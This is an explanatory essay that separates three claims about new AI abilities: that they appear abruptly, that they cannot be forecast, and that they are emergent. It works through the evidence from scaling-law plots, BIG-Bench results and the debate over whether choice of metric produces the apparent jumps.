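# Discontinuity, unpredictability and emergence as distinct claims about AI abilities

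## Three claims about new AI abilities and why they are separate

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It can also translate, answer questions, write software and do arithmetic, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks. For years developers have improved such models largely by making them bigger, and researchers who compared small and large versions found that the large ones had some abilities the small ones lacked.

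People tend to make three claims about a new AI ability, often in one sentence: that it appeared abruptly, that nobody could have forecast it, and that it is emergent, a word physicists and philosophers use for properties that a whole has and its parts lack. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an ability can appear abruptly when forecasters expected it to, or improve gradually and still surprise everyone. The distinction matters because one argument for caution with AI is that a developer may release a dangerous system without knowing what it can do, and that argument need not depend on all three claims.

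### Scale, loss and benchmarks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its parameters are adjustable numbers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so a lower loss is better. The error for each prediction is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one eighth gives 2.08.

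Scale means the size of a model or of its training, and it can be measured in more than one way. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, list the number of parameters, the size of the training set, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. These usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model, Gopher, but took about as much compute to train.

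Loss falls with scale so regularly that researchers can write the relation as a formula, called a scaling law. Most often it is a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b is 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a fifth. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Wei and colleagues report that the curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate what loss a planned model will reach before training it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares compute, data and parameters to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which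 too little of any one limits the result.

Users care whether a sum is correct or a program works, and hardly at all about the loss. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule, called a metric, for scoring the answers. An all-or-nothing metric counts an answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. Other metrics give partial credit, for instance according to the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Larger models do better on most benchmarks on average, but individual tasks can depart from this trend. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task makes up a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss over all text falls smoothly.

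### Abruptness

The abruptness claim holds that an ability goes from absent to present over a narrow range of scale or training time. Discontinuity is the strict form, a true jump with no values in between however closely one looks. The claim is incomplete without a specified metric, axis and set of models. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, discussed all three in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics.

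If a model answers 37 to the question "15 + 23", an exact-match metric gives it no credit, just as it would for −2.591. The score therefore doesn't change when a model progresses from a wild guess to a near miss, whereas a partial-credit score would. Wei replies that a person who asks for the sum wants 38, so exact match is the right metric. That is a reasonable view about what to measure, but in taking it Wei concedes that the shape of the curve depends on the metric.

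A logarithmic compute axis can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose that a score is proportional to compute and reaches 80 per cent at the largest model. Models with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute then score 8, 0.8 and 0.08 per cent. These four points form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis, which nearly everyone in the field uses, they stay near the bottom and then rise sharply. Wei responds that on one arithmetic benchmark, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained when he redrew the plot with a linear axis. He adds that the logarithmic axis is the natural one because developers increase model size by multiples.

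*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) measures models by loss instead of size, and counts an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Wei et al. had tried something similar in 2022, using a measure derived from loss, and concluded that these abilities should probably be viewed as a function of many correlated variables.

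The spacing between model sizes can also make steady growth look abrupt. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the last, so an ability that grew steadily from 62 to 540 billion would look like a single step on the plot. Critics put an extreme case to Wei, arguing that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would surely not answer at chance level while one with 1,000,001 answered 90 per cent correctly. He grants the point in theory, but maintains that the scores are flat below some threshold and that extrapolating a flat line would never have shown anyone the rise. This may well be true, but it supports the claim that the rise was hard to forecast, not the claim that it was abrupt.

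### Unpredictability

The unpredictability claim holds that a given forecaster, with the information available at a given date, could not have predicted when or whether an ability would arrive. The claim must also specify how much error is allowed, because a forecaster may easily predict that an ability will arrive within the next hundredfold increase in compute but be unable to predict that it will arrive between 10 and 13 billion parameters.

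Predictability varies widely from one quantity to another. Wei writes that OpenAI's researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. Both statements are about extrapolating results from smaller models, and a forecaster with a different method or better measurements might do better or worse.

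"Prediction" is also ambiguous. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, separates three senses of it. Logical prediction is calculating a whole's properties solely from its parts and their interactions. Historical prediction is foreseeing a phenomenon before anyone observes it. Dynamical prediction concerns chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start grows until it spoils any forecast. Superconductivity was not predicted in the historical sense. Theorists knew the laws that electrons and atomic nuclei obey, but experimenters found the phenomenon first, and their observations guided the theory that later explained it. Explaining an already known result in this way is called retrodiction. McKenzie also notes that surprise is subjective.

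The claim that nobody could have predicted an ability is strong, because one forecaster who predicted it through skill rather than luck would refute it. If some forecasters got it wrong, that shows only that they failed with the information and methods they had.

The unpredictability claim is about whether people can forecast an ability before a model has it. Ganguli and colleagues separately describe how developers may not know what a finished model can do. Because a model accepts any input, its creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities, even after training, until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals them. In principle, a forecaster could predict an ability and the developer could still neglect to test for it.

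### Emergence

The emergence claim is that a whole has properties its parts lack, and that these call for a new, more compact description at the level of the whole. McKenzie defines emergence by the new properties themselves. Shininess is emergent because a lump of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. The lump's mass is not emergent because it is the sum of the masses of its atoms. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), written from the perspective of complex systems research, emphasizes the compact description. A physicist could in theory describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics can predict its behavior from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

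Neither definition involves a date, a curve or an observer's surprise. Krakauer and colleagues say outright that there is no requirement of abrupt change.

In a language model, the parts are most naturally the parameters, and the whole is the network. A small model is not a part of a large one, so a plot of test scores across model sizes compares wholes with other wholes. On its own, it cannot show whether any of them has a property that its parts lack. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats every ability of every neural network, large or small, as emergent in this older sense, because programmers specify how the network learns but not how it should solve problems. Krakauer and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring evidence of new, compressed representations inside the network. Neither standard depends on whether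 a score rises suddenly.

### Everyday cases

Familiar things outside AI show how freely the three claims combine.

| Case | Abrupt? | Easy to forecast? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure rises as a pump fills a tank with gas | No | Yes | Yes |
| A student passes an exam | Yes | Yes | No |
| A share price drifts over a year | No | No | Yes |

Water freezes within a very narrow temperature range, and anyone with a thermometer can predict when. Ice is also rigid, so pushing one face of a block moves the whole block, and no single water molecule has this property. Predicting when water will freeze, though, relies on long experience of watching it happen. Someone who knew only the laws governing a water molecule and had never seen ice would find it much harder, so how easy freezing is to predict depends on who is predicting and what they have to work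 with.

Gas in a tank has pressure because its molecules strike the walls, while a single molecule has momentum but no pressure in any useful sense. Doubling the number of molecules at the same temperature roughly doubles the pressure. The pressure rises without a threshold, and an engineer can calculate it beforehand.

Suppose the exam's pass mark is 40. A chart that records only passes and failures shows a term of steady improvement as a single jump, when the student's score goes from 39 to 40. A teacher who has seen marks of 20, 28 and 35 on the practice papers can make a decent guess at when the jump will come. Nothing new emerges at 40, because the total is a plain sum, like the mass of the gold, and the examiners set the threshold by convention.

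A share price can move by only pennies at a time for a year, and professionals will still disagree about where it will end up. Market prices are also among CSET's examples of emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues mention stock prices as variables that let economists describe an economy without following every person in it. But a quantity can be hard to forecast without being emergent. The weight of the money in a charity collection box rises coin by coin and is just the sum of the coins' weights, yet nobody can forecast to the gram what it will be by Saturday.

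Another case, from physics, also bears on the choice of axis. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops suddenly, often by orders of magnitude. But McKenzie points out that a liquid and a gas differ only in degree, and that changing pressure and temperature along a suitable path can turn the same liquid into the same gas without a jump. He also lists systems, including glasses, that gain new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

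### How the claims came to be joined

A 2021 Stanford University report on large, general-purpose models called a system's behaviour emergent when it is induced implicitly rather than constructed explicitly, a definition based on how the behaviour came about. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021), a response by a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that this definition fitted self-organising systems better. It proposed using "emergence" for qualitative changes in behaviour that arise from varying a quantity, such as ice melting. It called phase transitions the "companion" of emergence and said that new behaviour often, though not always, appears quickly at some threshold.

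Steinhardt (2022) separated emergence from discontinuity more clearly than he had three months earlier. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a post from January 2022, he used "emergence" for qualitative change that comes from increases in scale and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. In his examples, enough uranium packed densely enough starts a nuclear reaction, which is a sharp change, while people in growing societies gradually stopped farming and took up specialised trades, which is a continuous one. He separated emergence from unpredictability less carefully. The post opens with quantitative changes that lead to "qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena", and he argued that emergence should make people expect behaviours that are not extrapolations of past trends, though he added that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far despite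 emergence.

Ganguli and colleagues combined the claims when they wrote that performance on a specific task can sometimes emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". Their explanation also mixes unpredictability with abruptness. To show how one ability can change abruptly while overall progress stays smooth, they draw a comparison with the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as an average for a season. The comparison illustrates unpredictability better than abruptness, because a day's weather can be unpredictable without changing suddenly.

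The definition of emergence that spread came from Wei and colleagues. They adapted Steinhardt's general definition, which they traced to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and narrowed it for language models, so that an ability counts as emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. From this they concluded that one cannot predict such abilities by simply extrapolating the performance of smaller models. They described scores that stay near random up to a critical threshold and are well above random after it, and called this pattern a phase transition. Steinhardt had used that term to mean only that a change was sharp. Wei and colleagues defined it as a dramatic change that nobody could have foreseen by studying smaller systems, so the term now implied unpredictability as well as abruptness.

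The word "thus" marks an inference from an ability's absence in smaller models to its unpredictability. The inference holds for a forecaster who has only the score that reads zero, because a row of zeros fits equally well with a rise at the next size up and with no rise ever. But the student's practice papers would also have produced a row of failures, and the teacher forecast the pass from the marks behind them. Whether other measurements would make a model's new ability predictable is an empirical question, which can't be settled by definition.

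CSET's explainer points out a related gap in the formal definition, which mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues rely on both. CSET notes that, taken literally, the definition would cover the basketball skills that professional players have but lacked at age five, even though those skills come from small improvements that compound over years. Wei and colleagues clearly wanted to exclude such cases. They warned that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they said that large models' wins over specialised ones on several benchmarks were not necessarily emergent, because the curves were smooth and predictable. They therefore applied a stricter test than the one they wrote down, and readers have to infer it from these exclusions.

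Later writers have treated the combined claims differently. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes to Wei and colleagues the view that predicting the abilities of scaled-up models will be impossible, omitting their qualification about simple extrapolation. In the same year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo named "sharpness" and "unpredictability" as two distinct features of the reported abilities, then argued that the choice of metric produces them. The computer scientist Tianshi Li replied in Quanta Magazine (2024) that they had not explained how to tell beforehand which metrics would show a jump, or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable". Her objection is compatible with the smooth curves they reported.

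Even people who have seen the problem find it hard to keep the claims separate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the competing definitions and concludes that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. Its next chapter opens by describing scores that hover near random and then jump, and calls that jump "This unpredictability". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with defining emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" once size or compute crosses a threshold, and only afterwards reports that others have contested the suddenness.

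## Test scores plotted against model size

The debate began with plots of test scores against model size. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave every version the same tests. The researchers used few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples in front of each question without further training on the task. Ganguli and colleagues later drew attention to the scores for three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent.

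DeepMind's Gopher produced a similar curve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the 280-billion version scored 60 per cent. The questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. On that assumption, a model that scores 30 per cent can answer about 7 per cent of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 60 per cent can answer about 47 per cent.

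Ganguli and colleagues' third case is less dramatic. Google trained a series of models to write short programs, and the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The rise stands out only because the previous hundredfold increase in size had improved the results so little.

Wei and colleagues collected many more such cases and listed the training compute of every model they used. The table shows five of these cases, each with the largest model that scored near chance and the next size up, which scored well above chance. The arithmetic test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Word in Context is a test of word meaning.

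| Test | Family | Last size near chance | Next size up | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

The last column limits how abrupt we can call these results. Gopher's score rose above its floor somewhere between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and there was no model in between, so we can't tell whether it rose gradually or jumped. The arithmetic results are much better evidence for the abruptness claim because the gaps between model sizes are smaller. GPT-3 passed its threshold at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and LaMDA, a Google model built for dialogue, at about 10²³.

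### How common the pattern was

Striking plots are easy to find among hundreds of tests, so it helps to know how many tests did not behave this way. BIG-Bench is a suite of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. For the 2022 paper, two co-authors sorted 210 of these tasks by hand. They judged that scores rose smoothly with model size on 58 tasks, and that scores stayed near chance up to some size and then rose well above it on 67. No model beat chance on 45 tasks. The remaining 40 fit none of these patterns, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to scale.

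About a third of the tasks showed the pattern, and nearly as many improved steadily. The sorting involved judgement, because the two co-authors had no fixed rule for what counts as "near-random". They thought any rule would introduce its own bias, so they labelled a task emergent only if they both agreed.

They also looked for the kinds of task most likely to show the pattern and found no clear trend, so knowing a task's subject would have been little help in forecasting whether it would show the pattern. Only two of the five highest-ranking categories involved reasoning, and arithmetic and mathematics ranked low. Even among arithmetic tasks, several labelled "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" jumped at the sizes in the table and another task had already jumped at about 1 billion parameters.

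### A formula for abruptness

The BIG-Bench contributors had a way to replace some of this judgement with a calculation, now usually called the emergence score. Put the models in order of size, from smallest to largest, and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

E = s × (y_max − y_min) / √( median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² )

The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores. The sign s is +1 if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one, and −1 if it is smaller. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring scores. A high E means the total gain was large compared with the typical step, which happens when most steps are tiny and one or two are much larger.

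Suppose five models score 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.80, roughly GPT-3's results on addition. The steps between them are 0.01, 0, 0.07 and 0.72, and the squares of those steps, in order of size, are 0, 0.0001, 0.0049 and 0.5184. Their median is the average of the middle two, 0.0025, and its square root, the typical step, is 0.05. The total gain is 0.80, so E = 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the scores instead climbed evenly from 0 to 0.80, each step would be 0.20 and E would be 4.

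The median matters because a single leap hardly affects it. If the formula used the mean of the squares instead, the leap of 0.72 would inflate the denominator, and the uneven series would score about 2.2, lower than the even one.

The formula does not include how far apart the models are in size, and its result depends heavily on which models happen to exist. Without the model that scored 0.08, E rises from 16 to 80. If instead three more models were trained between the two largest and scored 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, E would fall to about 6.7. The ability would be the same in all three cases. E is undefined for a perfectly clean jump, with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.80, because the formula divides by the typical step, which is zero.

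Even with perfect sampling, E would be relevant only to the abruptness claim. Nobody can calculate E until the largest model has taken the test, so it doesn't measure how hard the result was to forecast. It also gives no information about the parts of a model.

### The axis, the gaps and the floor

The logarithmic axis explains only part of the apparent jump in GPT-3's accuracy. Between the two largest versions, size grew about thirteenfold and accuracy tenfold, so accuracy grew slightly less than proportionally. On a linear axis, a straight line through those two points passes close to the origin, so the steep part of the curve would look unremarkable. But that line gives about 5 per cent at 6 billion parameters, and the versions below that size scored under 1 per cent. The curve therefore does bend near the bottom, which is consistent with the bend Wei still saw when he redrew a related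 plot with a linear axis.

Wei also answered a critic who asked why the data on such a plot should follow a straight line rather than an exponential or another curve. He agreed that it makes sense to use logarithms on both axes. Accuracy is often zero, and zero has no logarithm, so he plotted the error rate instead and reported that the shape stayed the same. This check is weaker than it sounds because it hides small gains at low accuracy. A model that improves from 0.1 to 1 per cent correct has become ten times as accurate, but its error rate has only moved from 99.9 to 99 per cent, a change no reader could see on the plot, whether or not the axis is logarithmic.

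The gaps between models are a harder problem because redrawing the plot can't fill them. GPT-3's versions roughly double in size from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, then jump to 175 billion. LaMDA has thirteen versions, most of them two or three times the size of the one before, so its curve is the least affected by this problem. But LaMDA's versions also differ in training data. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, whereas Google trained the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA on 132 billion tokens and the 68-billion-parameter one on 292 billion. The version that passed the threshold was therefore also trained on more than twice as much text, and the plot can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

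Wei's reply to the complaint about sampling is partly that developers don't have models at such fine intervals. This describes developers' experience well, since a company that goes from 62 to 540 billion parameters skips every size in between, but it is less convincing about the ability itself, which may have no threshold.

Wei also accepts a complaint about the definition of emergence. A model with one or two parameters can do nothing, so every ability is absent at some small size and present at a larger one. He credits the computational linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting that anyone who calls an ability emergent should state the size below which it is absent.

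Models that differ a good deal can score alike at the floor. A model that gets 0.5 per cent of sums right will score zero on a 100-sum test about three times in five, exactly like a model that cannot add at all. Guessing blurs multiple-choice tests in the same way. One BIG-Bench task in the 2022 paper, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions. If each had four options, a model that guessed would usually get between 3 and 13 right, and one that could answer a tenth of the questions and guessed the others would get about 10. It also matters how close to chance a score must be to count as "near" it. On MMLU, Wei and colleagues describe the small models as no better than guessing, while Ganguli and colleagues describe Gopher's as a little better than chance. Seeing differences beneath the floor requires a different metric, which is why Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later re-scored GPT-3's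 arithmetic with partial credit.

None of these objections applies to one group of Wei's examples, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Rescaling the horizontal axis cannot turn a fall followed by a rise into a steady rise, and adding more models in between would not remove the fall. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have got even the direction wrong. These examples are strong evidence for the unpredictability claim, at least against forecasters who extrapolate, but weaker evidence for abruptness, since scores can fall and recover gradually.

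Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Small models do worse with it than when asked for the answer directly, and large models do much better. Wei and colleagues put the crossover for LaMDA at about 10²³ FLOPs and count the technique as an emergent ability because it brings no benefit below that scale. But a crossover can happen without a jump in scores, because if scores with the technique start lower and rise faster than scores without it, the two lines will eventually cross even if both are straight.

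### Thresholds that move

The evidence suggests that the size at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the ability. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA took almost the same training compute, about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but only GPT-3 scored above the floor on the arithmetic test. This makes size thresholds less useful for forecasting, because one family's curve may not show the builders of the next family what to expect.

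PaLM lowered the threshold for some tasks. Its 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the 175-billion GPT-3 and the 137-billion LaMDA had not, although it used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be due to better training data, with more code and more languages, and to design changes such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody has tested these explanations one by one at full scale, because each test would require training another very large model.

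Smaller models have since become much better at addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models add, tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. They answered between 98.5 and 100 per cent of simple additions correctly, whereas GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had managed 8 per cent on three-digit ones. The two sets of questions are different. Developers also now train small models on much more text than GPT-3 was trained on, so the compute threshold has probably fallen less than the parameter threshold. Still, the 13 billion parameters in the 2020 plot turned out not to be the minimum size for arithmetic.

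The same happened with instruction following, the ability to do a new task from a written description. One team found that training on examples of instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more. Soon afterwards, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and that they did not mean to claim that any particular scale was necessary.

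The order in which related abilities appear can be easier to predict than the exact model sizes at which they appear. GPT-3 began to manage three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. A forecaster who had seen the three-digit result could reasonably have predicted that longer sums would need a larger model, but the plot gave little indication of how much larger.

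### Word in Context

The collection's Word in Context test is relevant to forecasting because researchers tried to explain its flat curve before anyone knew how it would continue. Each question gives two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. With several examples it reached about 55 per cent on the practice portion of the data, but the gain did not appear to come from scale and it disappeared on the official test.

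GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or its training objective might be a poor fit for the task. When GPT-3 processes a word, it can use only the words before it, and it is trained to predict the next token. The developers proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. An alternative objective was denoising, in which the model learns to restore damaged text.

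Chinchilla also stayed at chance on Word in Context, with nearly twice GPT-3's training compute. Google then trained PaLM, which reads from left to right as GPT-3 does. The version with 62 billion parameters took slightly less compute than GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion took about eight times as much. Performance rose well above chance between these two versions, without the change of architecture that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

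We can learn little from this about how abrupt the rise is, because all of it falls in a single ninefold gap in compute. Like any comparison of whole models, it is not evidence for or against the emergence claim.

These results give the unpredictability claim some support. In 2020 GPT-3's developers had eight scores at chance, and a reader who took their diagnosis as a forecast would have concluded that making the same kind of model bigger was unlikely to work. Two years later, PaLM showed that conclusion was wrong. But the developers had offered only possible reasons and a remedy, and did not estimate the probability that a larger GPT-3 would succeed. Their remedy, a model that reads in both directions, might also have passed at GPT-3's size, since PaLM's result shows only that the change was unnecessary.

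Word in Context is also memorable because its flat line ended, so the hand-sorted BIG-Bench tasks give a fairer sample. On 87 of them, GPT-3 and LaMDA never rose above chance, but some version of PaLM did on 42. A forecaster who assumed that every flat line would stay flat would have been right about the other 45, barely more than half. PaLM differed from the earlier models in its data as well as its size, so scale alone doesn't account for all 42. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that still defeated every model prime candidates for future emergence, while allowing that some abilities might never appear. They couldn't tell from the flat curves which tasks were which.

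## What changes when the same answers are scored differently

Exact-match scoring gives a nearly correct answer the same zero as a nonsensical one, so a score can stay at zero while models improve. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this to explain the reported jumps. They proposed that larger models get steadily better at predicting each token, and that the researcher's choice of metric makes this progress look like a leap. They also proposed that having too few test questions adds to the illusion by making the smaller models look wholly incapable.

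### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would serve. The probability that the model gives the correct token is then p = e^(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards zero.

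Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is p^L. Token edit distance is a less strict metric that counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Its average is about L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for five-token answers, using α = −1 for simplicity, so that doubling a model's size halves its loss.

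| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Average tokens wrong | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 69 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

From the first row to the third, the chance of getting a given token right less than doubles, but the share of perfect answers rises about nineteenfold. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20-token answers, the same four models would get about 0.0001, 0.08, 12 and 82 per cent perfectly right.

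Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one carrying mistake can make more than one digit wrong, so errors tend to cluster. They keep the assumption because the curves it produces look like the published ones.

Multiple-choice accuracy works differently, because an answer is marked correct if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from 0 to 1, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't change the mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a hidden score that rises gradually with scale and a mark that is given only above a threshold. But benchmark questions differ in difficulty, so models should cross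 the threshold at different sizes for different questions, which would smooth the average. A sharp rise across a whole benchmark requires models to cross the threshold on many questions at about the same scale, and the threshold alone does not explain why they would.

The number of questions also matters, because a short test can give a score of zero to a model that would sometimes answer correctly. A model with p = 0.3 gets a five-token answer right about once in 410 attempts, and would need about 1,200 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A computer can generate that many sums instantly, but experts writing an examination by hand cannot.

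### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family, because OpenAI let the public query it. In March 2023 it was available in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. They then generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

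This is good evidence that exact-match scoring had hidden real ability in the smaller models. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so any bend between those two sizes would not show up.

The second test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results, because outsiders could not query most of the other model families. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed possible jumps according to the emergence score. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

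The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often contributors used those two metrics. If they used them for most tasks, most abilities of any kind would show up under them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others.

They also looked up LaMDA's Brier scores on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better. This comparison is more convincing than the count of metrics because it keeps the task and the model family fixed.

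With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combination would probably show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, although the figures they multiply give roughly 90,000. Either number is large enough to make a chance jump likely.

The third test was to create jumps deliberately in image-processing networks, where researchers had not reported abrupt new abilities. In networks that compressed and rebuilt small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but they can't establish that a metric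 produced any particular jump in a language model. For that, the argument depends on the evidence from GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", not that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. They grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people judge answers in an all-or-nothing way. They also allow that some abilities might appear abruptly for other reasons, such as a break in the power law that governs the loss.

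### Kinks that survive the change of metric

Wei replies that a person who asks for a sum wants the right answer. This point does not contradict any of these results. CSET similarly argues that a model which almost performs a task is often not much more useful than one that can't perform it at all, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this. Wei adds that partial credit is arbitrary. For example, if the correct sum is 38, edit distance gives 37 and 98 the same credit because each has one wrong digit, though 37 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60.

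His factual objection is more damaging. He points to a BIG-Bench task in which models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols dictionaries use for pronunciation, where the loss itself has a large kink. He also plots several partial-credit metrics from BIG-Bench that still rise sharply at the same threshold as the all-or-nothing score. If the loss on a task bends sharply, the first step of the mirage argument fails for that task. These few examples show that the argument does not cover every case, but they give little evidence of how many it misses.

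The most systematic challenge comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters were trained from scratch and tested on copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, two sets of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. This threshold was the same for all three models.

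Du et al. then re-scored the two examinations with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss at which accuracy began to rise, then rose too. The Brier score improved both before and after that threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But Du et al. argue that the early improvement was not progress on the questions.

On questions with four options, each equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du et al. therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and count only improvements below it. This rule isn't perfect, because an overconfident model could know something and still score worse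 than 0.75. In their experiment, however, accuracy was at chance while scores were worse than 0.75, which supports their reading.

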